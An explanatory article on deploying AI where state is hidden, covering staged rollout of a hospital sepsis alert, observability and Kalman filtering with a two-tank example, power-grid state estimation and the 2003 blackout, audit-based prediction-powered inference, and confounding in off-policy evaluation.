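# Deploying AI in systems whose state cannot be observed: staged rollout, monitoring and verification

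## Hidden state, unknown causes and deployment in stages

Staged deployment means putting an AI system to work in steps. Developers test the system on stored records, then run it on live data without showing staff its outputs, then let it act on a small share of real cases, and enlarge that share as evidence comes in. The practice matters most in hospitals, power grids, road networks, online platforms and industrial plants, where instruments do not measure everything important and operators only partly understand cause and effect. A software team can switch on a prediction model in every ward of a hospital group within a day, but finding out how the model affects patients takes far longer.

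In control engineering, the *state* of a system is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. A *measurement* is a reading that depends on the state, usually on only part of it, and usually contains some error. The *hidden state* is the part that cannot be measured directly with the available instruments. A thermometer measures a patient's temperature, but no bedside monitor measures the number of bacteria in the blood or the strength of the body's reaction to them.

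### A hospital alert and its three difficulties

A hospital alert can warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate from an infection. The illness is usually sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Every hour, a computer calculates the patient's risk from their heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, and sends a nurse a message if the risk is above a threshold.

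Nobody can see the infection directly, so the alert and the doctors both rely on *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for ones nobody can measure. *Infection, Sepsis and the Inflammatory Response* lists temperature, white cell count and two blood proteins, C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, as supporting signs of infection. It also reports that researchers have identified hundreds of candidate molecules but found none specific to sepsis.

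*Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, a survey by Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), shows how much doctors disagree about which patients have sepsis. The researchers contacted about 575 physicians, mostly intensive-care specialists, and 94 classified five written cases. The cases described the whole hospital stay, so the doctors were judging with hindsight. Agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is unanimity; the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% of the doctors chose septic shock, the gravest category, and 30% chose none of the categories. Doctors who felt strongly confident about the definitions agreed no better than the rest. The doctors were nearly unanimous only on the fifth case, which the researchers wrote to be unmistakable. The response rate was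 low, nine in ten respondents worked at academic hospitals, and the 2015 definitions have since changed, although Rhee and colleagues note that the newer ones still rely on a clinician's judgement that an infection is present. To count the hospital alert's correct warnings, a developer needs a list of patients who really had sepsis, and that list depends on who draws it up.

A second difficulty is that the outcome arrives late or never. Laboratory cultures for suspected sepsis may come back negative, and positive ones often take two days or more to yield a usable result, according to *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*. The doctor has to decide about antibiotics well before then. A patient who recovers on antibiotics after a negative culture may go home without anyone determining what the illness was.

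The third difficulty is knowing whether the alert helped, which even a perfect test for infection would not show. Suppose the alert fires, a doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient recovers. Nobody observes the same patient on the same night without the alert. The alert may have brought treatment forward by six hours, repeated what the nurse had already noticed, or drawn her away from a sicker patient in the next bed.

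Better instruments reduce the first difficulty and longer follow-up reduces the second, but neither helps with the third, which requires comparing patients treated with the alert to similar patients treated without it. Hospitals have sometimes deployed alerts with weak evidence even of their predictive accuracy. The 2026 review *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* recounts that the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alert, was already in widespread use when independent researchers tested it. They found that it separated septic from non-septic patients poorly, missed many cases and risked overwhelming staff with alerts. That result concerns the model's predictions and leaves open how the alert affected patients.

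### Two tanks and one sensor

Hidden state and causal knowledge look like separate problems, but a small example from control theory shows how closely they depend on each other. Two tanks of water stand side by side, and each loses a fixed share of its contents every hour. The only sensor reads the total. Write x₁ and x₂ for the litres in each tank, a₁ and a₂ for the share that each keeps from one hour to the next, and y for the reading:

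x₁(t+1) = a₁x₁(t),  x₂(t+1) = a₂x₂(t),  y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

If both tanks keep 90% of their contents each hour and the sensor gives a combined reading of 100 litres now, it will read 90 in an hour and 81 an hour later, whether the tanks started with 60 and 40 litres or with 10 and 90. Because the operator already knows the rate, they can calculate every later reading from the first, so they learn no more about the split from a thousand readings than from one.

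Now suppose the first tank keeps 90% and the second 50%, and the readings are 100 and then 74. The operator has two equations, x₁ + x₂ = 100 and 0.9x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 74, whose only solution is 60 litres in the first tank and 40 in the second.

Engineers call a system *observable* when its readings determine its state in this way, and they have a general test for it. The lecture slides *Observability* set the test out for a system with one sensor. Let the matrix A describe how the state changes from step to step and the row C describe what the sensor reads. Stack C, CA, CA² and so on, with as many rows as there are hidden quantities, and the system is observable if the resulting matrix is invertible. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems 2014, Lecture 2*, gives the version for readings at separate moments, where the matrix is simply the set of equations that link successive readings to the starting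 state. For the tanks C is the row (1, 1), and the second row holds the two shares:

```
Equal drain rates            Different drain rates

O = | 1     1   |            O = | 1     1   |
    | 0.9   0.9 |                | 0.9   0.5 |

determinant = 0              determinant = -0.4
not observable               observable
```

A matrix with determinant zero has no inverse. Here the second row is a multiple of the first and adds no new equation.

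Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove the general result behind the example in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. If two subsystems are each observable alone and their outputs are added into a single reading, the combined system is unobservable exactly when the subsystems share an eigenvalue. For a tank, the eigenvalue is the fraction of water it keeps. To prove the result, they look for a pattern of levels that keeps its proportions over time and adds up to zero at the sensor. With equal drain rates, one litre more in the first tank and one litre less in the second is such a pattern. With unequal rates, the only patterns that keep their proportions have all their water in one tank, so the sensor registers them.

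Gilbert (1963) warned in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* that a part of the system that does not appear in the outputs may grow until it causes physical damage. For example, if an operator measures only the total water in two tanks, a pump moving water from one to the other can bring a tank close to overflowing without changing the reading.

The second calculation worked because the operator knew the drain rates. This is causal knowledge, because a drain rate describes how strongly this hour's level determines the next. Suppose the operator believes that the second tank keeps 60% an hour when it keeps 50%. The same two readings now yield about 47 and 53 litres, and the operator cannot detect the mistake from the arithmetic. If the operator knows neither rate, there are four unknowns, and two readings cannot fix them. If the rates differ, four exact readings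 would be enough to recover both rates and the level that goes with each, but not to tell which tank is which. Real sensors also have errors, which matter more the closer the rates are. A one-litre error in the second reading shifts the estimate for each tank by 2.5 litres if the rates are 90% and 50%, but by 100 litres, the whole contents of both tanks, if they are 90% and 89%.

An operator whose tanks drain at the same rate can still work out the hidden state by changing how fast one of them drains. Pouring a known amount of water into a tank doesn't help, because the observability matrix depends on A and C and not on the input. Opening an extra valve on the first tank for an hour does help, provided the operator knows how fast the valve drains, because it changes that tank's drain rate and therefore a number in the second row of the matrix. Doctors do something similar when they give fluid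 to a patient with a racing heart and watch the response, since infection and dehydration can produce the same pulse but respond differently to fluid.

### Deciding on a belief

The standard mathematical description of acting under these conditions is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which someone acts repeatedly on a system, sees only imperfect signs of its condition, and wants a good total result over time. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by the sets of possible states, actions, and observations; the probability that each action turns one state into another; the reward for each action in each state; and the probability of each observation given the resulting state.

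Since the decision-maker cannot know the state, it acts on a *belief state*, a probability for every state the system might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. A command to move east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends the robot west, and a robot that would hit a wall stays where it is. After the robot tries to move east, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. It then looks and does not see the goal. This is informative because it rules out cell 3, and rescaling the others to add up to one gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.74.

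Kaelbling and colleagues reject acting on the most likely state alone as a general rule, because a decision-maker that keeps no record of its own uncertainty cannot tell when to gather more information. A doctor who thinks infection is 51% likely should often order a test that would be pointless at 99%. Their framework also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. Treating a patient, for example, changes the illness and yields evidence about it.

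The framework makes the demanding assumption that the planner has what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. In the tank example, this means knowing the drain rates. Hospitals do not have a complete model. *State estimators*, the algorithms that turn readings into estimates of hidden state, also need a model of some kind.

### Causal structure and hidden confounders

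The hospital does not know the *causal structure*, meaning which things in the system affect which others, and how strongly. Falling blood pressure may predict death, but a drug that raises the pressure may still fail to prevent it. A model that only predicts does not need to distinguish causes from other predictors, but a hospital that acts on its predictions does, because the choice of action depends on what the action will change.

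Records of past treatment are a poor guide to cause and effect when a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor, affects both the action taken and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 look grey and unwell to an experienced nurse, who doesn't record this impression but makes sure that 80 of them get antibiotics early. Of those 80, 16 die (20%), as do 6 of the 20 treated later (30%). Among the 100 who look well, 1 of the 20 treated early dies (5%), as do 8 of the 80 treated later (10%). Early treatment goes with a lower death rate in both groups. But the records lack the nurse's impression, so they show only 17 deaths among all 100 patients treated early and 14 among all 100 treated later. A developer who took the difference between those totals as the effect of early treatment would build a system that delays antibiotics.

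### The steps and their questions

Each step of a deployment supplies a kind of evidence that the step before it could not. Two terms help to keep them apart. A *stage* is a period in which the AI system acts on a fixed share of cases, sites or users. *Exposure* is the amount of real activity the system has affected, which one can count in cases, miles, hours or users. For the hospital alert, the usual sequence looks like this:

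| Step | What the alert does | Question the step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Calculates risks for former patients | Would it have picked out the patients who went on to deteriorate? |
| Silent trial | Runs on current patients while staff see none of its outputs | Do the data arrive in time, and do the predictions hold for today's patients? |
| Limited stage | Sends messages to staff on one or two wards | Do staff understand the alert and act on it, and does any frequent or obvious harm appear? |
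| Wider stages | Sends messages on more wards, with comparable wards going without | Do patients fare better with the alert, and does that hold in other places? |
| Full use | Sends messages everywhere | Does it go on working as patients, equipment and treatments change? |

The alert does not affect any patient's care in the first two steps, so these steps can show that it predicts well but not that it helps anyone, however many patients they cover. Once staff respond to the alert, a patient saved by it appears in the data as one who never deteriorated.

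Recent medical reviews propose much the same order. *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* sorts the evidence into three levels: historical data, live predictions that do not influence care, and systems in clinical use with measurable effects. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, on reproductive health, splits the clinical level in two. A workflow pilot examines whether clinicians understand the tool, why they override it and whether it changes decisions as intended. A separate impact study then compares patients' outcomes with those of a concurrent group. The review also recommends that hospitals suspend the system whenever required inputs are missing or performance leaves preset limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, a tool must meet the requirements of each step before moving to the next.

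These sequences are recommendations based on argument rather than experimental results. They also differ in how they handle the third difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, on drugs for an irregular heartbeat, places a randomised trial between early clinical use and routine surveillance. The joint-replacement pathway goes from supervised use to monitoring and audit, with no step comparing patients treated with the tool to those treated without it. A hospital could complete that pathway, find every measure steady, and still not know whether its patients would have done as well without the tool. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how such systems fare after development, notes more broadly that writers tend to cite studies of very different designs together, as though all of them supported the same claims about clinical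 use.

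## Estimating a state that no sensor reports

Grid operators use a model of the network to calculate hidden quantities from the available readings. Hospitals and online platforms rarely have a model that good, but they can instead pay for accurate measurements of a random sample of cases. Both methods give usable estimates, though either can be wrong without any visible sign.

### Predicting and correcting

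A state estimator for a system that changes over time usually repeats two steps. It predicts the new state from the last estimate and a model, then corrects the prediction with the latest reading. The best-known version is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

The two tanks from the previous section, which keep 90% and 50% of their water each hour, illustrate one cycle. At noon the operator estimates that the first tank holds 60 litres, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error) of 10 litres, and that the second holds 40 litres, with a standard deviation of 6. The operator multiplies each estimate by the fraction of water the tank keeps, which predicts 54 and 20 litres at one o'clock. The standard deviations shrink in the same proportions, to 9 and 3 litres. The predicted total is 74 litres, but the sensor reads 84.

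The extra 10 litres could be in the first tank, in the second, or just an error in the sensor's reading, which has a standard deviation of about 3.2 litres. The filter divides the 10 litres among these explanations in proportion to their variances (the squares of the standard deviations), which are 81, 9 and 10. It therefore adds 8.1 litres to its estimate for the first tank and 0.9 to its estimate for the second, and attributes the remaining litre to sensor error.

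| | First tank | Second tank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at noon | 60 ± 10 | 40 ± 6 | 100 |
| Prediction for 1 pm | 54 ± 9 | 20 ± 3 | 74 |
| Estimate after a reading of 84 | 62.1 ± 3.9 | 20.9 ± 2.9 | 83 |

A single reading of the total has more than halved the uncertainty about the first tank. The next cycle starts from the new estimates. Engineers normally add variance at every prediction to account for disturbances the model leaves out, such as a slow leak. Otherwise the filter's calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking and it gives new readings less and less weight. If the tanks drained at equal rates, the split between them would be unobservable. The filter would still produce a figure for each tank, but the split would depend on the operator's first guess, however many readings arrived.

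### Redundant meters on a power grid

The state of a power grid is the voltage at every *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Each voltage has a magnitude and a phase angle, which describes its timing relative to the rest of the grid. Anyone who knows these values can calculate the flow on every line, but only if they also know which lines are connected, as *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (2026) points out. The same paper describes weighted least squares as the industry's standard method for estimating the state. It takes one snapshot with more readings than unknowns and finds the state that best fits those readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters. The gap between a reading and its fitted value is the *residual*.

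Suppose that one line brings power into a substation and two lines, north and south, carry it away. If losses are negligible, the incoming flow equals the sum of the outgoing ones. The south line has a meter at each end, and every meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. The four readings contradict one another, and the best fit is 57.6 megawatts north and 44.8 south:

| Meter | Reading | Fitted value | Residual | Residual ÷ its standard deviation |
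|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | 100 | 102.4 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| North | 60 | 57.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| South, near end | 52 | 44.8 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| South, far end | 40 | 44.8 | −4.8 | −3.1 |

The *chi-squared test* checks whether the readings as a whole fit badly. Dividing each residual by 2, squaring the results and adding them up gives 21.6. With four readings and two unknowns, ordinary meter errors would push this sum above 6 only about one time in twenty, so at least one reading is probably bad. The *largest normalised residual test* then picks out the reading of 52, which has the largest figure in the last column. The other three readings agree exactly on 60 megawatts north and 40 south.

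The operator needed two spare readings to find the faulty meter. Without the far-end meter on the south line, the other three readings would still disagree, but their normalised residuals would be equal in size, so the operator could not tell which meter was at fault. Bad readings that agree with each other are worse, because they can make the test reject a good meter. If the incoming meter also read 12 megawatts too high, the readings of 112, 60 and 52 would be consistent, and the test would reject the accurate far-end meter.

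Some gross errors go undetected even when they occur alone. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction*, note that a bad reading at a *leverage point*, where one meter has an unusually strong influence on the fit, can pull the estimate towards itself and leave only a small residual. A failed terminal that reports zero can also do more damage than a missing reading, because the estimator has to fit a false value, whereas a missing reading only leaves it with less data. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) draws this distinction.

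Jolotia and Pareek also removed meters from simulated networks. Weighted least squares produced no estimate for a 118-bus network once half the meters were gone, even though 362 readings remained for 235 unknowns. Many of those readings repeated information about the same parts of the network. The method produced phase angles for a 33-bus network with one unmetered bus, but they were less accurate than each bus's historical average, and the bad-data checks did not reveal the problem.

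One proposal replaces the state-estimation calculation with a pretrained AI model for tabular data. The model receives 500 past sets of readings with the states estimated at the time, plus the current readings, and predicts the current state. It produced a complete estimate at every level of metering tested. With all meters working, its phase angle errors were 1.5 to 2 times those of weighted least squares. When the readings at six buses contained large errors, its angle errors grew 1.8 to 5 times, compared with 2.5 to 12.7 times for weighted least squares with bad-data detection.

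Because the model returns a complete estimate even when few readings remain, an operator may not notice that the estimate is poor. With only 5% of the readings, the model beat the historical average by a factor of 1.3 to 4, so on the worst network its estimate was little more informative than the average. Weighted least squares would have returned no estimate, which would have warned the operator. The model also needs past examples from the current network layout. Learned estimators still need a separate check on the data. In *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025), corrupting 10% to 50% of the inputs considerably increased a neural network's errors, unless a statistical test corrected the bad readings first.

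### The blackout of August 14, 2003

Small mistakes can leave a control room without a working state estimator, as happened before the 2003 North American blackout. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003), by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, estimates that the outage affected an area with 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

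MISO, now the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, oversaw grid reliability in a region that included northern Ohio. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and fed its results to a *contingency analysis* program, which simulates the loss of a line or generator and warns the operator if other equipment would then overload. MISO still considered both tools under development.

At about 12:15 pm the estimator's solution differed from the readings by more than the permitted margin, because a line had gone out of service but the network model still showed it as connected. An analyst switched off the automatic runs while he looked for the cause, corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 1:00 pm. He then went to lunch, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on.

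MISO's staff discovered this at about 2:40 pm and restarted the automatic runs, but the estimator could not find a solution. A second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and shut down at 2:02 pm. A neighbouring coordinator, PJM, supervised that area, and MISO's model did not receive the line's status automatically. An engineer suspected the line by 3:09 pm, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. The engineer kept trying to solve the model with the line in service for another twenty minutes, until the operator telephoned PJM. The estimator and the contingency analysis were fully automatic again at 4:04 pm, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

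Meanwhile, the grid around Cleveland had become fragile. A large generator, Eastlake 5, had shut down at 1:31 pm, and without the contingency analysis MISO could not see that losing a major line would now overload others. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, failed shortly after 2:14 pm, and nobody in the control room realised for over an hour. From 3:05 pm, FirstEnergy's lines began to fail as they touched overgrown trees. By about 3:46 pm, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron may have been the only way left to avert the blackout, but nobody did so.

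The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's area. It mattered because the estimator's model still showed the line as working, so the estimator could not match the model to the actual power flows. The mismatch checks exposed both wrong line statuses, but the estimator was left switched off after one was corrected, and correcting the other had to wait for a telephone call. A working estimator would have allowed an earlier warning, though FirstEnergy's staff might not have acted on it, since they discounted other calls about trouble on their lines.

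Control rooms still lose such tools. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the grid. Its *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 events involving control-room management systems between October 2013 and April 2019. Companies reported them voluntarily, so the true number may be higher.

### AI in grid control rooms

In 2025 and 2026, large grid operators described AI mainly as an aid to staff. PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." He lists forecasting, outage planning and operator training among the possible uses, and PJM already has a tool that helps staff review applications from new power plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas operator ERCOT, similarly describes software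 that makes real-time recommendations to operators. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a locally hosted AI tool for control-room alarms, the function that FirstEnergy lost in 2003.

Language models add another risk because they can state a wrong number fluently. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends that trusted engineering software produce every figure and that a separate check verify it before an operator sees it. In *GridMind*, Jin and Kim (2025) built a system along these lines, in which language models call conventional power-flow software. It solved standard test networks correctly with every language model they tried. Neither safeguard would have been enough for MISO, because reliable software still misrepresents the grid if its input shows a dead line as live.

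Other projects replace the physical calculation with a learned model. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes models that learn how a grid behaves from data on voltage, power and frequency. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose teams built them, says they make studies of new connections up to a thousand times faster. Operators could then examine many more scenarios than the handful they study now, but the speedup doesn't show that the answers are accurate for conditions outside the training data.

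Operators also depend on each other's decisions, which they may be unable to foresee. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes simulations in which the whole grid's performance began to slip as more operators acquired AI, because those without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those who had it. A company may also struggle to trace its own system's decisions afterwards. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. By contrast, investigators of the 2003 blackout could follow MISO's estimator almost minute by minute.

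### Random audits against a costly measurement

Residual tests work on a power grid because physical laws relate the readings to one another. No comparable law connects a patient's temperature, white cell count and infection. A hospital can instead check its proxy for infection against a better but more expensive measurement in a random sample of patients.

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often patients with an infection wait too long for treatment, and calls each such case a failure. A computer rule searches the records and flags 3.0% of 10,000 cases. Specialists can judge a case far more reliably by reading the full notes, but this takes them an hour. They review a further 500 cases, which the hospital draws at random from the same wards and months, and the rule scores these too:

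| | Specialists find a failure | Specialists find no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the case | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Rule does not flag it | 12 | 472 | 484 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

In the audit, the rule flagged 3.2% of cases, but the true rate was 5.0%, so the rule underestimated the rate by 1.8 percentage points. Adding 1.8 points to the 3.0% from the large sample gives a corrected estimate of 4.8%.

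The margin of error has two parts, one for the correction and one for the large sample. The rule was wrong in 15 of the 500 audited cases, 12 times in one direction and 3 in the other, which gives its errors a variance of 0.0297. The flags in the large sample have a variance of 0.0291. The 95% margin is therefore

1.96 × √(0.0297/500 + 0.0291/10,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 points, for a range of roughly 3.3% to 6.3%. The audit alone would give 5.0%, give or take 1.9 points, and the hospital would need about 760 reviews to match the combined method. The rule alone would give 3.0%, give or take 0.3. That is the narrowest range of the three, and it is wrong because more cases reduce random error but leave the rule's bias where it was.

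This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They trace the formula for an average to the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

The rule can be any AI model, however crude, but the audit must meet certain conditions. In the basic version, the audited and unaudited cases must be independent draws from the same population. The guarantee no longer holds if doctors choose which cases to review, or if the hospital reviews one month and applies the correction to the next, though Angelopoulos and colleagues offer extensions for some kinds of change between the two groups. Reviewing only flagged cases would take less work, but the specialists would confirm 13 of the 16 flags and never see the 12 failures that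 the rule missed. The developers must also build the rule without using the audited cases, since a rule fitted to those cases will look more accurate than it is. The margin above relies on a large-sample approximation, so it becomes unreliable when the audit contains only a few errors.

A poor rule can make the combined estimate less precise than the audit alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to multiply the rule's predictions by a weight before combining them with the audit. A weight of 1 gives the calculation above, and a weight of 0 gives the audit-only estimate. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. In the hospital's case the best weight is about 0.75, and using it instead of 1 barely changes the result.

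### How proxies and reference tests fail

An AI system can improve a proxy while making the true outcome worse. Paracetamol lowers a fever without treating the infection behind it, so if doctors judged a system by how soon temperatures returned to normal, it could score well by recommending paracetamol. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs suppressed the beats, but patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

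An old audit does not protect against this. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system that prevents many of the delays that the rule can detect but causes others that it can't. The flagged rate falls from 3.0% to 2.0%, while the true failure rate rises from 4.8% to 6.0%. If the hospital adds the 1.8-point correction from its old audit, it gets 3.8% and wrongly concludes that care has improved. Only a new audit would show that the gap between the flagged and true rates has grown to 4 points. Hospitals therefore need to repeat the audit after each important change. To compare patients treated with and without the system, they need to audit both groups.

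The specialists' verdict may be wrong, although prediction-powered inference treats it as the truth. Physicians in the survey by Rhee and colleagues often disagreed about the same written case. Suppose specialists recognise 90% of real failures and wrongly report a failure in 2% of sound cases. An apparent failure rate of 4.8% then corresponds to a true rate of about 3.2%. Most of the gap comes from the false reports, because sound cases are much more common than failures. Reviewing 5,000 cases instead of 500 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. The hospital can correct the estimate only if it knows both error rates, which requires a better test or further assumptions.

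Errors shared by the rule and the specialists are harder to discover. If the specialists see the rule's verdict before reading the notes, they may adopt its mistakes, and the audit will overstate the rule's accuracy. Even if they don't see the verdict, the audit can overstate accuracy when the rule and the specialists rely on the same misleading laboratory result. Hiding the verdict deals with the first problem. Having a second specialist review some cases independently measures ordinary disagreement, but it won't reveal mistakes that both specialists make.

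### When the causal model is wrong

The tank estimator gave 62.1 and 20.9 litres after the sensor read 84. Suppose a valve on the second tank had jammed partly shut, so that the tank kept 75% of its water instead of 50%. If the tanks held 60 and 40 litres at noon, they would hold 54 and 30 litres at one o'clock, and the sensor would again read 84. The estimator, still using the old drain rate, would assign most of the extra water to the first tank. Its estimate for the second tank would be 9.1 litres too low, with a stated standard deviation of only 2.9 litres.

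A residual test would not catch this. The combined uncertainty of the prediction and the sensor had a standard deviation of 10 litres, so a 10-litre difference between them was normal. An hour later the sensor would read 71.1 litres against a prediction of 66.3, also within the normal range. An operator who saw a long run of readings above the prediction would know that something was wrong with the model, but not whether the cause was a jammed valve, a faulty sensor or water coming in from elsewhere.

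Grid planners have faced this problem in practice with solar, wind and battery plants. These plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose settings determine how the plant responds to a fault elsewhere on the network. NERC analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output by nearly 15 gigawatts in total, and found that planners' models had not reflected how poorly the plants would perform. An operator with a correct estimate of every voltage just before a fault can therefore still be wrong about the fault's effects.

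A model that predicts well may also fail to predict the effect of an action. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that learns that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions. To judge whether a vehicle is safe, engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility worsens or a sensor degrades, and they can't determine that from a correlation.

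## What testing on past records can show

The quickest way to test an AI system is to run it on stored cases and compare its outputs with what happened. A developer can test it on the records of hundreds of thousands of patients without putting anyone at risk. A model that cannot identify the sick patients in old records is unlikely to do better on a ward, but good results are harder to interpret. Scores can fall once a model moves to live data, and the records reflect both the patients' illnesses and the care their doctors chose.

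### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with an infection. Half were severely ill and half mildly ill, which the doctors could see at the bedside but did not write down. They gave a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones:

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
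| Mild | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

If the patients within each group are otherwise alike, the drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% among severe patients and from 10% to 5% among mild ones. But a developer working from the records sees only the bottom row, where 25% of treated patients died, compared with 16% of the others. The death rate was higher among treated patients, despite the drug's benefit, because four in five of them were severely ill.

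If the doctors had treated all 2,000 patients, 350 would have died, compared with 500 if they had treated none. Their actual choices led to 410 deaths. An AI system that learned from the bottom row would withhold the drug from everyone and cause 90 more deaths than the doctors' choices did.

A deployed system also lacks information that the doctors had. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats this missing information as a separate problem from the hidden confounder in the old data, which here is severity. Recording severity would help with both problems, so before collecting more cases, a developer should ask doctors what they look at when deciding whom to treat.

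### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the methods learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

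The project's most accurate models were neural networks. A common measure of accuracy is the *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome higher than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the patient's characteristics. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma pattern in a neural network, but they couldn't see what other patterns of the same kind it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

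Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model in which the contribution of each characteristic can be shown as a separate graph. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, it slightly outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. It also associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these last two results had the same explanation as the asthma result. Missing values also reflected doctors' judgement. Patients with no recorded result for a blood test of kidney function had a lower risk, apparently because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

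The researchers could repair this model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph, but an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the need. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data, so the asthma rule improved the model's predictions for them, and deleting it would tend to lower the score. Someone had to recognise the pattern as medically implausible, which is much harder for a less familiar disease.

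### Estimating the effect of different decisions

Developers who want to know how a new decision rule would have performed can use *off-policy evaluation*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the method estimates the results of one policy from records produced under another. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likelier to choose than the doctors were:

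estimated death rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of patients, and yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise. The patient's recorded condition is xᵢ, and the treatment they received is aᵢ. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment for a patient in that condition, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors would choose it.

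Suppose the hospital had recorded severity and wanted to evaluate a policy of treating everyone. Doctors treated severe patients with probability 0.8, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because they also represent the many mild patients who went without the drug. Untreated patients get a weight of zero. The estimate is (1.25 × 240 + 5 × 10)/2,000, or 17.5%, which is correct.

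Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted patients:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 2,000² / 6,250 = 640

The 2,000 records therefore provide roughly as much information about this policy as 640 equally weighted patients would. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the analyst would calculate that doctors treated everyone with probability 0.5 and give each treated patient a weight of 2. The effective sample size would rise to 1,000, but the estimate would be 25% instead of 17.5%, so a large effective sample does not protect against bias from a hidden confounder such as severity.

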